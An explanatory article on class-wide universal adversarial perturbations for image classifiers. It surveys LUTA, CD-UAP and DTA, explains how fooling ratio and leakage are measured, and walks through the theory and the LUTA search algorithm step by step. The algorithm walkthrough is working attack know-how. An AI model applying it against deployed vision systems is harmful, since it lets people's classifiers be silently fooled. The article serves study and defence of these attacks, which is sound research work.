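# Class-wide adversarial attacks on image classifiers

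## What a class-wide attack is and how it is measured

A class-wide adversarial attack adds the same small pattern of pixel changes to every image a classifier receives. The pattern makes the classifier mislabel images from one chosen category, while its labels for other categories stay mostly the same. In an example from *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021), the classifier labels an ostrich as a German shepherd but still labels a jellyfish with the same pattern correctly. That paper is the extended account of the Label Universal Targeted Attack (LUTA), a method from 2019. Two related methods followed LUTA. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) describes the class discriminative universal adversarial perturbation, and *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the double targeted attack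 (DTA).

The source class is the category under attack, and the target class is the wrong label that the attacker wants for it. The CD-UAP and DTA papers instead call the source class the "targeted class", and the DTA paper calls the wrong label the "sink" class.

### Logits, loss and gradients

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually between 0 and 255, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and labels the image with the class that has the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if a network with three classes gives a photograph logits of 4 for ostrich, 2 for zebra and 1 for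 bus, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to a particular label. In the example it is 0.17 for "ostrich" and 2.17 for "zebra". Training usually lowers this loss for the correct labels by adjusting the network's weights while holding the images fixed. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each of the image's 150,528 values changes. A small step against the gradient of the "zebra" loss makes "zebra" more probable. Akhtar and colleagues show this by treating the loss as linear near the image. An attack that uses the network's weights and gradients is called a white-box attack.

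### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget limits the size of the pattern, so that the attacker cannot paint a zebra over the ostrich. Size is measured by a norm, a single number for the whole pattern. The maximum norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The LUTA and DTA experiments both use a maximum-norm budget of 15 out of 255, so no red, green or blue value changes by more than 15, about 6% of the range. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, and Akhtar and colleagues set its budget at 4,500. The two budgets are of similar size. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a pattern that changed every value by exactly 15 would have a Euclidean norm of about 5,820, so 4,500 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 11.6. But a Euclidean budget does not limit each value separately, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few places.

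These limits are looser than those in much of the earlier work. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives 10 out of 255 as a popular choice. The class-wide attacks used a limit of 15, which is 50% higher, so their success rates should not be compared directly with rates measured at 10.

The altered image's pixel values must also stay within the permitted range. Carlini and Wagner (2016) call this the box constraint in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. One way to meet it is to clip any value that falls outside the range. If the maximum is 255, a pixel at 250 can rise by at most 5, even when the pattern would add more, so the change that reaches the network differs slightly from image to image.

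### Between one image and all images

The oldest attacks of this family fit a perturbation to one image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change *r*, by the Euclidean norm, that makes a network give an image *x + r* a chosen wrong label *l* while keeping every pixel value in range. They found such changes, hard to see by eye, for every sample they tried on the networks they studied. Linear classifiers have the same weakness, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. These attacks have a drawback for the attacker, who must run a new search for each new image.

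In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one pattern *v* that changes the network's label for most natural images, whatever they show. The norm of *v* must stay within the budget, and the probability that *x + v* and *x* get different labels must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is the share of failures the attacker will tolerate. Once *v* is found, the attacker only has to add it to each new image.

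A class-wide attack lies between a single-image attack and a universal attack. It keeps the universal attack's fixed pattern but restricts which images the pattern should fool. Benz and colleagues observe that their formula includes the other two attacks as special cases. It describes a targeted attack on one image when the set of source images is a single picture, and a universal attack with a fixed wrong label when the set is the whole dataset.

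Papers outside this small group use terms loosely. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines a targeted universal perturbation as a pattern that sends a large set of inputs to one label, without restricting those inputs to a source class. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) applies "universal" to a pattern shared by images of a single class, which in its experiments is the handwritten digit 1, 4 or 9. This definition requires only that most of those images receive a wrong label. It sets no condition on the other digits, so it covers half of what a class-wide attack has to do.

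### The formal problem

Write *K(x)* for the label that the classifier gives to image *x*, *p* for the pattern, *t* for the target class and η for the budget. In the version of Akhtar and colleagues, the attacker looks for a *p* that meets three conditions:

- for images *x* of the source class, the probability that *K(x + p) = t* is at least γ;
- for images *x* of the non-source classes, the probability that *K(x + p) = t* is below γ;
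- the norm of *p* is at most η.

The constant γ is the success rate the attacker requires. Taken literally, the second condition is weak. With γ at 0.8, a pattern that sent 80% of ostriches and 79% of everything else to "German shepherd" would satisfy it. The conditions therefore indicate which probability should be high and which should be low, and the quality of an attack depends on the gap between them. Benz and colleagues describe the aim as two competing objectives, raising one rate and lowering the other, and say that a trade-off between them is inevitable.

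Zhang and colleagues define an untargeted version, in which the attacker picks a group of source classes and any wrong label for their images counts as success. Their condition on the other images is stricter than LUTA's, since most non-source images must keep exactly the label they had before the attack. The targeted form is stricter about the source images, which must receive the label the attacker chose. For example, an attacker who needs a car to read a "turn right" sign as "turn left" gains little if the car reads it as a speed limit.

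### When selectivity matters

The attacker in these papers has the network's weights and a set of labelled images, and computes the pattern in advance. During the attack, the attacker adds the pattern to every input without checking what it shows, so the pattern's effect on classes other than the targeted one matters. An attacker targeting ostriches who could check each image's class first would add the pattern only to ostriches, and it would never affect jellyfish.

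*Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) describes an attack that places a mostly translucent sticker with small printed dots over a camera lens. The dots appear as faint blurred spots in every picture the camera takes. Li, Schmidt and Kolter chose the dots' positions and colours to make the classifier mistake objects of one class, such as keyboards, for another, such as computer mice. The objective they optimised sums only over images of the source class, so it does not penalise a sticker that also makes the classifier mistake other objects for computer mice, although other objects are bound to pass in front of the lens.

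Attacks on medical images show the opposite arrangement. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked large pre-trained networks that analyse tissue images, and ranked attackers by prior knowledge. The best-informed attacker has an exact copy of the patient's image and can fit a perturbation to it, the next knows only the diagnostic category, and the least informed knows neither. For the attacker who knows the category, they trained one pattern per tissue class and added each pattern only to images of its own class. Such a pattern does not need to be selective, because the attacker chooses which images receive it. An attacker who has the image itself does better to fit a perturbation to it. The fitted perturbations reduced accuracy to zero on the images they were made for, whereas the class patterns left it at 29.8% on images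 they had not been trained on.

Researchers usually want an attack to be selective so that it is harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues argue that users soon notice a universal perturbation because it makes the network fail on everything, while errors in one category attract less attention. The LUTA and DTA papers make the same argument. It is plausible, but it is about the people who watch a system, and the scores in this literature measure only the classifier. How well a score reflects concealment depends on what it counts.

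### What each measure counts

The **fooling ratio** is the share of source-class images that receive the target label in a targeted attack, or any wrong label in an untargeted one. The targeted ratio doesn't count images that receive a wrong label other than the target, and neither ratio measures the effect on other classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues originally defined the ratio as the share of images whose label changes, so an image that the network mislabeled before the attack and labels correctly after it also counts as fooled. In the LUTA tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the ratio for one source class is based on 50 test images, so each image changes it by two percentage points. At a ratio of 80%, the standard error from sampling alone is nearly six points.

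**Leakage**, in the LUTA sense, is the share of non-source images that the pattern pushes into the target class. Benz and colleagues report the same quantity as the "targeted fooling ratio" of the non-source classes. Images pushed into any other wrong class do not count, so a pattern can make the classifier fail on most classes and still show low leakage, provided the errors scatter over many labels. Images that belong to the target class have to be excluded, or their correct labels will be counted as leakage. Including them hardly matters with 1,000 classes, but with ten it could add as much as 11 percentage points.

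Zhang and colleagues measure the **absolute accuracy drop**, which is accuracy without the pattern minus accuracy with it, separately for the source classes and the rest. The attacker wants a large drop for the source classes and a small one for the others, and the gap between the drops, source minus non-source, combines these two goals. An accuracy drop covers errors of every kind and accounts for mistakes the network already made without the pattern. It does not record which wrong label an image received, so it cannot show whether a targeted attack produced the intended label. The drop also cannot exceed the starting accuracy, which was 65.2% for the source classes in one of their experiments. The gap does not show the size of either drop, since drops of 80 and 20 percentage points give the same gap as drops of 60 and 0.

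A later paper, *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023), uses "leakage" differently. It presents SingleADV, an attack on one class that also tries to keep the heat maps of explanation tools unchanged. Its formal constraint, like LUTA's, concerns only non-source images that the network assigns to the target class, but its "leakage rate" is the share of non-source test images that the network misclassifies in any way. By that definition, a ResNet-50 with the 74.9% accuracy the paper quotes would have a leakage rate of about 25% on unfiltered test images before any attack.

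They then compare an average of 33% for SingleADV with 41.5% for the LUTA attack and conclude that SingleADV is more selective. The comparison supports that conclusion only if both averages include the same kinds of errors. The leakage that Akhtar and colleagues published for LUTA counts only errors that produce the target label. At the budget of 15, it averages about 31% over their four networks, slightly below SingleADV's figure.

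### How the measures disagree

Invented numbers make the differences visible. Take a test set with 100 ostriches, the source class, and 1,000 images of other animals, none of them zebras, the target class. Without a pattern the network labels 90% of each group correctly. Three patterns produce these results, with percentages for the shares and percentage points for the drops and the gap:

| | Ostriches labelled zebra (fooling ratio) | Accuracy drop, ostriches | Others labelled zebra (leakage) | Accuracy drop, others | Gap between drops | All errors on others (SingleADV's "leakage rate") |
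|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pattern A | 80 | 80 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Pattern B | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Pattern C | 20 | 85 | 2 | 5 | 80 | 15 |

Patterns A and B fool the same share of ostriches. Measured by leakage, A is four times as selective as B, but it lowers accuracy on the other animals twice as much, because it moves 450 of them to wrong labels other than "zebra". Pattern C has the widest gap and the lowest leakage of the three and would be an excellent untargeted attack, but it fails four times out of five for an attacker who needs the label "zebra".

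Every column also treats the two groups separately, but a system in use receives them mixed. If 100,000 images arrive, spread evenly over 1,000 classes, and the attacker uses pattern A, then 80 of the 100 images in the source class, ostriches, are classified as zebras. At 5% leakage, so are 4,990 images from the other non-zebra classes, or about 62 for each intended error. For a camera whose images are half ostriches and half other animals, the same pattern with the same scores would produce 16 intended errors for every leak.

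## Why one perturbation can move a whole class, and why it spills over

### Shifted logits in a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, *z_k = w_k · x + b_k*, where *w_k* holds the weights for class *k* and *b_k* is the constant. Adding a pattern *p* to the image changes that logit by *a_k = w_k · p*. This change does not depend on the image *x*, so the pattern shifts the logits of an ostrich image and a jellyfish image by the same amounts. One pattern can therefore move a whole class if the images in it start with similar logits.

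Since the highest logit decides the label, a source image receives the target label *t*, and an image of a non-source class *c* keeps its own label, under these conditions:

- for a source image, *a_t − a_k > z_k − z_t* for every class *k* other than *t*;
- for an image of class *c*, *a_k − a_c < z_c − z_k* for every class *k* other than *c*.

Suppose there are only three classes: the source, the target and one bystander class *c*. The attacker can lower the source logit without harming bystander images, because the source is a wrong label for them. The harder part is setting the target's gain over the bystander class, *a_t − a_c*, which must exceed *z_c − z_t* on every source image but stay below it on every bystander image. Leaving the budget aside, a perfectly selective pattern exists when the bystander logit's largest lead over the target among source images is smaller than its smallest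 lead among bystander images. With more classes, the same condition applies to each bystander class, and the shifts must also keep the bystander classes from overtaking one another.

An invented example shows how much the choice of shifts matters. It lists logits and shifts in the order source, target, bystander.

| Shift | Source image | Its label | Bystander image | Its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
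| None | (10, 4, 5) | source | (3, 4, 10) | bystander |
| (0, 7, 0) | (10, 11, 5) | target | (3, 11, 10) | target |
| (−7, 2, 0) | (3, 6, 5) | target | (−4, 6, 10) | bystander |
| (−7, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 5) | bystander | (−4, 4, 10) | bystander |

Raising only the target logit cannot be selective here. The target trails by 6 on both images, so any rise large enough to make the classifier label the source image as the target does the same to the bystander image. If the source logit is lowered by 7, the target needs to rise by only a little over 1 to overtake the bystander class on the source image. Lowering only the source logit moves the source image to the bystander class, which counts as success only in an untargeted attack. The loss functions of class-wise attacks therefore usually push one logit down and another up.

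An image has far more pixel values than there are classes, so some pattern can usually produce any chosen set of logit shifts, but that pattern may exceed the budget. With a maximum-norm budget η, the pattern that raises the target most relative to the source sets every value to +η or −η, following the sign of the matching entry of *w_t − w_s*. This pattern also shifts the other logits, and the attacker must give up some of the gain to hold them still. That is harder when classes are similar. If the source and a bystander class are two breeds of dog with nearly equal weights, a pattern that lowers one logit also lowers the other. Separating the two logits by 7 takes a pattern whose Euclidean norm is at least 7 divided by the norm of *w_s − w_c*, so the minimum grows as the classes become more alike.

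Overlap within classes causes the rest of the spill-over. The shift (−7, 2, 0) takes another bystander image from logits (3, 9, 10) to (−4, 11, 10), so it leaks into the target class. Another source image goes from (10, 4, 7) to (3, 6, 7) and lands in the bystander class. The target would have to gain more than 3 on the bystander class to fool this source image, but less than 1 to spare the bystander image, so no constant shift can do both. The attacker has to accept more leaks or fewer fooled source images, the trade-off that Benz and colleagues describe.

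### A test of the linear account

Deep networks are not linear, but a small pattern changes each logit by roughly the dot product of the pattern and that logit's gradient at the image. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) relies on this approximation. It collects the gradients of a layer's outputs in a Jacobian matrix and computes the pattern that the matrix amplifies most. According to the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues, this method fools networks on more than 60% of ImageNet validation images after using only 64 images. This suggests that the gradients at different images have much in common. They still differ, so the same pattern shifts some images more than others. This makes the pattern's effect less predictable, but it also lets an attacker look for a pattern that shifts source images more than others, which is not possible with a linear classifier.

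*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) uses a much cruder simplification, which replaces the whole network with one linear classifier. The best maximum-norm attack on a linear classifier is ε times the sign of *w_t − w_l*, where ε is the budget, and *w_l* and *w_t* are the weights for the image's current label *l* and the class *t* with the nearest boundary. Because the nearest class depends on the image, the method replaces *w_t* with the average weights of all classes other than *l*. To build the linear classifier, it copies the deep network, removes the nonlinear activation functions and replaces max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, with averaging. The remaining layers multiply out to a single matrix with one row *u_k* per class. To get the pattern for class *j*, the method subtracts *u_j* from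 the average of the other rows and multiplies the sign of the result by ε. This takes one gradient calculation per class and no training images.

With a budget of 10 out of 255, these patterns fooled five ImageNet networks on between 33.8% (ResNet-50) and 51.7% (VGG-F) of images. Random patterns fooled them on 8 to 10%. Patterns computed from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 48.1% of images, more than they fooled ResNet-50 itself, so the linear copies seem to contain directions that several networks share.

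Gupta and colleagues also measured how much each simplification lowered the attack's success rate. On VGG-16, an attack that used the gradient at each image succeeded on 99.4% of images. Aiming at the average of the other classes instead of the nearest one reduced this to 96.2%, and using the linear copy reduced it to 46.0%. The last step also replaced a separate pattern for each image with one pattern for the class, so the 50-point drop does not isolate the effect of the network's nonlinear parts.

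Fooling rates varied widely between classes. On VGG-16, they were below 20% for 77 of the 1,000 classes and above 80% for 37. A class's fooling rate differed by only 11 percentage points on average between VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the classes themselves.

This experiment supports only half of the linear account. The pattern lowers the source logit relative to the average of the rest, much like the shift (−7, 0, 0), and does not target a particular wrong label. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add one pattern to every image to stop a filter from ever reporting "inappropriate", but they assumed an attacker who knows each image's class and did not measure what a pattern does to other classes.

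They also directly examined decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where a classifier's top two logits are equal. For pairs of handwritten digits, they took an image of one digit and an altered copy that the network classified as the other, and found the point between them where the two logits were equal. They fitted a plane to many such points and computed R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. For an ordinary network, 38 of 81 boundaries had an R² of at least 0.9. With adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network as training examples, none did, and most values were close to 0.

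The hardened network also lacked shared directions of attack. Gupta and colleagues collected perturbations fitted to single images and extracted the five directions that best described them. A random mixture of the five fooled the ordinary network on 36% of images and the hardened one on 1.7%. These results come from small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which are much simpler than photographs.

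### Shared normals

The geometric theory starts from *r(x)*, the smallest change that gives an image a new label. This change points toward the nearest decision boundary along the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. In the paper that introduced universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the normals for many images on a network called CaffeNet. A small number of directions described most of these normals. If the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the normals would have spread evenly over all of the roughly 150,000 dimensions of image space.

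To test whether these directions mattered, they drew a random pattern with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100. It fooled nearly 38% of new images. A random pattern of the same size from the whole image space fooled 10%, and the pattern from their search algorithm fooled 85%. Shared normals thus explain why universal patterns fool more images than random noise does, but a random pattern from the space they span is still far less effective than the one the algorithm found.

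*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into a theorem. Its flat model treats the boundary near each image as a plane at a distance of 1. Suppose nearly all normals lie almost entirely in one *m*-dimensional subspace, with at least a share 1 − ξ of each normal's length inside it. Then adding or subtracting some pattern *v*, with a norm of at most √(*em*)/(δ(1 − ξ)), changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images. The proof draws *v* at random from the subspace. A random direction in *m* dimensions has a component of about 1/√*m* along any given normal, so a length of order √*m* is enough to reach the plane. Random noise in the full *d*-dimensional image space needs a length of order √*d* to reach it.

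For a linear classifier with *L* classes, the normals to the decision boundaries are the differences *w_i − w_j*, which span *L* − 1 dimensions. With 1,000 classes, that is 999 dimensions, compared with 150,528 for the full input space of 224 × 224 RGB images. The square roots of these numbers are about 32 and 388.

The theorem lets the attacker add *v* to some images and subtract it from others, whereas a class-wise attack uses the same sign throughout. With only two classes, using one sign makes the attack selective, because the pattern carries one class across the boundary and pushes the other further from it. With many classes, the boundaries around the target have normals *w_t − w_k*, which all contain *w_t*. A pattern along *w_t* therefore moves images of every class towards the target, as the shift (0, 7, 0) did in the example.

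The flat model is too weak to explain deep networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the normals of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the guaranteed pattern large. Even for a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the theorem guarantees an 85% fooling rate only for a pattern about 350 times as long as the distance to the boundary. That distance is roughly 50 for ImageNet by their figures, which makes the pattern that fooled 85% of images on CaffeNet only about 40 times as long.

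### Curved boundaries

Their second model adds curvature. If the boundary curves towards an image along some direction, a pattern in that direction reaches the boundary sooner than if it were flat. The theorem assumes a subspace of *m* dimensions in which the boundary near almost every image has a curvature of at least κ along all but a share β of the directions. Under this assumption, there is one pattern that, added with the same sign to every image, changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ − β of them. The pattern's norm is at most √(2 log(2/δ)/*m*)/κ + 1/√κ, so stronger curvature permits a smaller pattern.

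The evidence comes mainly from a small network, LeNet, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the curvature of the boundaries near 100 images and kept the most positively curved directions. The boundaries near other images also curved positively along those directions. Random patterns from the subspace spanned by these directions, at a fifth of the norm that random noise would need, fooled nearly 85% of validation images. The group's earlier algorithm reached a comparable rate but required at least 2,000 training images. Random patterns from the subspace of normals fooled far fewer images. CaffeNet's boundary also curved strongly along the universal pattern that the earlier algorithm found, although that algorithm does not use curvature.

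The planes that Gupta and colleagues fitted do not contradict this, because a surface can be nearly flat in most directions and bend sharply in a few. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that random cross-sections of the boundary were almost flat. Gupta and colleagues attribute the weakness to linearity, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute it to curvature. Planes fitted the hardened digit network's boundaries badly, yet the network resisted shared patterns, so curvature alone does not make a network vulnerable. The curvature also has to lie in the same directions for many images.

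In both theorems, any change of label counts, on images of any class. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, came closer to class-wise attacks by repeating the curvature analysis for each class separately. For "frog", for example, they moved images from other classes to their boundary with that class and averaged the curvature there. As they moved images along the most positively curved directions, the network labelled a growing share of all images "frog". On one CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint diamond-shaped striping changed a deer's label to "frog", and the effect depended little on which image received it. Moving frog images along the most negatively curved directions changed their label to another class. These effects resemble the shifts (0, 7, 0) and (−7, 0, 0) from the linear example.

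Jetley and colleagues also plotted the frog logit for many images as the striping grew stronger. The curves had almost the same shape and differed mainly in height, so the logit was approximately a function of the image's component along the striping plus a function of everything else. This is the closest that a deep network comes to the constant shift *a_k*, and it suggests that an attacker could combine a direction that lowers the source logit with one that raises the target logit. But each curve follows a single direction, so the curves do not show how well such a combination would work.

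The resemblance to a linear classifier is also limited. Adding the striping and subtracting it both pushed images towards "frog". In a linear classifier, subtracting it would reverse every shift caused by adding it.

The same directions also account for much of the network's accuracy. When Jetley and colleagues reduced images to their components along the most curved directions, relatively few directions often preserved most correct labels, while the flattest directions contributed little. A defender who suppresses the vulnerable directions therefore also loses accuracy.

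### Images as noise

In 2020 Zhang, Benz and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They argued that a universal perturbation carries features of its own and that the images behave like noise added to it. To test this, they fed a network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and recorded all 1,000 logits each time. They took the dominant part to be the one whose logits had the higher Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with the logits of the sum.

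They first checked the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, adding each pair together and giving the sum to the network VGG-19. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. In the other 555 pairs, the network gave the sum a third label, and the two correlations were closer together, averaging 0.63 and 0.33. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range, the correlation between an image and its noisy version was 0.91.

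A universal pattern aimed at "sea lion" gave the opposite result to the noise test. When the pattern was added to an image, the logits of the sum followed the pattern's logits and had almost no correlation with the image's. An untargeted universal pattern also dominated the image, though less strongly. With perturbations fitted to a single image, the sum's logits still correlated more strongly with the image's than with the perturbation's, even though the network mislabeled the sum. The main demonstration uses one randomly chosen image, so these correlations illustrate the claim but are limited evidence of how well it holds for other images.

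If the images are only noise, an attacker should be able to compute a pattern from unrelated pictures. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with three other photograph collections. With a budget of 10, patterns computed from ImageNet sent an average of 75.0% of test images to the target on VGG-16 across eight target classes, and patterns from MS-COCO sent 75.1%. Across the five networks they tested, no collection fell more than about 7 percentage points below ImageNet. But patterns computed from plain white images or Gaussian noise performed worse, so real photographs contribute something that noise does not, and the phrase "like noise" overstates the finding.

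This account predicts that class-wise attacks will spill over into other classes. A pattern that determines the logits almost by itself gives an ostrich and a jellyfish the same label, because it overrides the features that distinguish them. To affect only ostriches, a pattern must override their features while leaving the image enough influence for the network to recognise a jellyfish. Untargeted universal patterns fit this prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their pattern made GoogLeNet assign images from many classes to the same few wrong labels, although the algorithm had not targeted any label. They hypothesised that these labels occupy large regions of image space.

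Zhang and colleagues present their explanation as independent of curvature, but they agree with Jetley and colleagues that universal patterns behave like features of a class. Patterns drawn from curved subspaces and patterns computed from unrelated photographs both succeed, and these results are compatible, so neither experiment is enough to choose between the explanations. In their later survey, Zhang and colleagues described research into why universal perturbations exist as "still in its infancy".

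### The reach of the proofs

The geometric theorems apply to any classifier that meets their assumptions, but researchers can check those assumptions in a deep network only by sampling images and measuring the boundary near each one. The theorems give sufficient conditions for a universal pattern but set no upper limit on leakage. For a chosen pair of classes, the linear account shows which logits to move and why similar classes are also affected. It cannot predict the fooling ratio or leakage of a particular deep network, because those depend on how the shifts vary from image to image, which researchers can only measure by experiment.

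Stronger proofs exist for very small networks. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer networks with two possible labels, trained on data that form well-separated clusters in *d* dimensions. They proved that training by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, produces a network that classifies new data well but changes its answer under a perturbation much smaller than √*d*. Another network of the same kind would classify the data correctly and withstand perturbations of order √*d*, but training does not find it. The harmful perturbation depends on the data distribution, not on the test example or the trained network. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had proved a related result for training examples, again with one perturbation that works on the whole dataset.

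These proofs attribute the weakness to training, which fails to find a robust solution even though one exists. They do not cover networks with many layers or many classes, so they cannot describe a pattern that moves one class and leaves 998 others unaffected. Even some shallow networks may not have this weakness. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) conjectures that, on similar clustered data, gradient flow would find a robust classifier if the network used a modified version of the standard activation function.

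## How the perturbation is computed

The theory does not give a pattern for any particular network, so an attacker has to search for one. LUTA, CD-UAP and DTA all search in the same general way. They start with a pattern of zeros, apply it to a random batch of training images, and use the gradient of a loss to change the pattern slightly. They repeat the update hundreds of times with new batches. Wang and colleagues report that their 2025 patterns, each made for a single tissue class, had little effect on other classes, which they attribute to the design of the attack.

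The simplest way to compute the perturbation is to use only images of the source class. Zhang and colleagues and Benz and colleagues both tried this, but their perturbations also made the networks fail on most images of the other classes. All three methods therefore use images of the other classes as well. In each method, one part of the loss moves the network's predictions for source images away from their label, and another keeps its predictions for the remaining images unchanged.

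### LUTA step by step

Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019) published the algorithm in *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, and their 2021 paper repeats it almost unchanged. The attacker supplies the network, a set of source images, a set of non-source images, the target label, the budget η, a batch size *b* and the required fooling ratio γ. Each iteration has seven steps:

1. Draw *b*/2 source images and *b*/2 non-source images at random.
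2. Subtract the current pattern *p* from every image and clip the pixel values to the range 0 to 255.
3. For each source image, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the target label. For each non-source image, compute the gradient of the loss for its correct label.
4. Scale the non-source gradients to the same average length as the source gradients, and average the two groups.
5. Update two running averages, one of this combined gradient and one of its square.
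6. Divide the first running average by the square root of the second, rescale the result so that its largest entry is 1, and add it to *p*.
7. If *p* exceeds the budget, bring it back within the limit.

LUTA accumulates gradients in *p*, so step 2 subtracts *p* to move an image towards lower loss. The pattern that the attacker finally adds to images is −*p*. Clipping inside the loop ensures that the gradients are computed on images the network could receive.

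Step 3 uses the target label for source images and the correct label for non-source images. In an attack that makes the classifier label ostriches as zebras, the source gradients lower the "zebra" loss on ostriches, while the non-source gradients lower the "jellyfish" loss on jellyfish and the "bus" loss on buses. Lowering the correct-label loss on non-source images does more than the formal problem requires, because that loss rises whenever an image loses probability to any wrong label, not only to the target.

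### Balancing the two gradients

The combined gradient in step 4 is

*g = ½ (G_source + ρ · G_other)*

where *G_source* and *G_other* are the average gradients of the two groups. The scaling factor ρ is the average length of the individual source gradients divided by the average length of the individual non-source gradients, both by the Euclidean norm.

Without ρ, the source images would usually dominate the average. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of the chosen label is the label's probability minus 1. If the network gives a jellyfish a 99% probability of being a jellyfish, this derivative is −0.01. If it gives an ostrich a 0.1% probability of being a zebra, the derivative is −0.999, about a hundred times as large. The gradients with respect to the pixels will often differ by a similar factor, so the jellyfish would contribute little to an unscaled average.

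The scaling gives individual gradients the same length, but the averages can still differ in length because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. The average of 64 equal-length gradients keeps their full length if they all point the same way, but has only an eighth of it if they are all at right angles to one another. The source gradients all push one kind of image towards one label, while the non-source gradients push many kinds of image towards many labels. The source gradients therefore probably cancel less, and so still have more influence on each step than the formula suggests.

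### Running averages and the size of a step

Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so LUTA smooths the gradients before using them. It borrows its method from Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks, but applies it to the pattern instead of the weights. At iteration *n*, the two running averages are

*m_n = 0.9 m_(n−1) + 0.1 g_n*

*q_n = 0.999 q_(n−1) + 0.001 g_n²*

with the square taken separately for each pixel value. The direction of the step is *m_n* / √*q_n*.

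This ratio is larger in size for pixel values whose gradients are consistent. Suppose the gradient for one value is 0.2 in every batch, and the gradient for another alternates between 0.2 and −0.2. After many iterations, √*q* is 0.2 for both. For the consistent value, *m* is also 0.2, so the ratio is 1. For the alternating value, *m* alternates between about 0.01 and −0.01, so the ratio never exceeds about 0.05 in size. A third value with a steady gradient of 0.002 would also have a ratio of 1, because the size of a consistent gradient cancels out.

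Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. After *n* iterations, the expected value of *m* is only 1 − 0.9^*n* times the true average gradient, and the corresponding factor for *q* is 1 − 0.999^*n*. Akhtar and colleagues therefore multiply the ratio by √(1 − 0.999^*n*) / (1 − 0.9^*n*), which is 0.316 at the first iteration. They include this correction because their experiments start the main search from an already useful pattern. However, the correction has no effect on the pattern, because it multiplies every entry of the step by the same number and the step is then rescaled to make its largest entry 1.

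Because of the rescaling, at least one pixel value changes by exactly 1 out of 255 in each iteration, and most change by less. With a maximum-norm budget of 15, no value can reach the limit in fewer than 15 iterations. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only the sign of each entry, so it changes every value by the same amount. Akhtar and colleagues avoid this because dividing by √*q*, which is always positive, never changes a sign, so taking the sign would discard the information in *q* about consistency. In the first iteration, however, *m* is a tenth of the gradient and √*q* is about 3% of the gradient's absolute value, so the ratio has the same size for every pixel value with a nonzero gradient.

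Akhtar and colleagues compared versions of the search with and without the running averages in one test on MobileNet-V2, with airship as the source class and school bus as the target. Both averages substantially reduced the number of iterations needed to reach a given fooling rate, and the researchers saw similar behaviour in their other experiments.

Step 7 depends on the norm. For the maximum norm, LUTA clips each entry separately. With a budget of 15, an entry of 15.4 becomes 15 and an entry of −6 stays the same. For the Euclidean norm, LUTA shrinks all entries by the same factor. With a budget of 4,500, it multiplies a pattern with a norm of 4,800 by 0.9375. A variant for studying networks omits this step, so the pattern can grow without limit.

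### The two-stage start and the stopping rule

In their experiments, Akhtar and colleagues ran the search in two stages. The first stage uses only source images, computes every gradient for the target label, and runs for 100 iterations with a batch size of 64. The second stage starts from the resulting pattern and uses the full algorithm, with 64 source images and 64 non-source images in each batch. The first stage is meant to save computation by giving the full search a better starting point.

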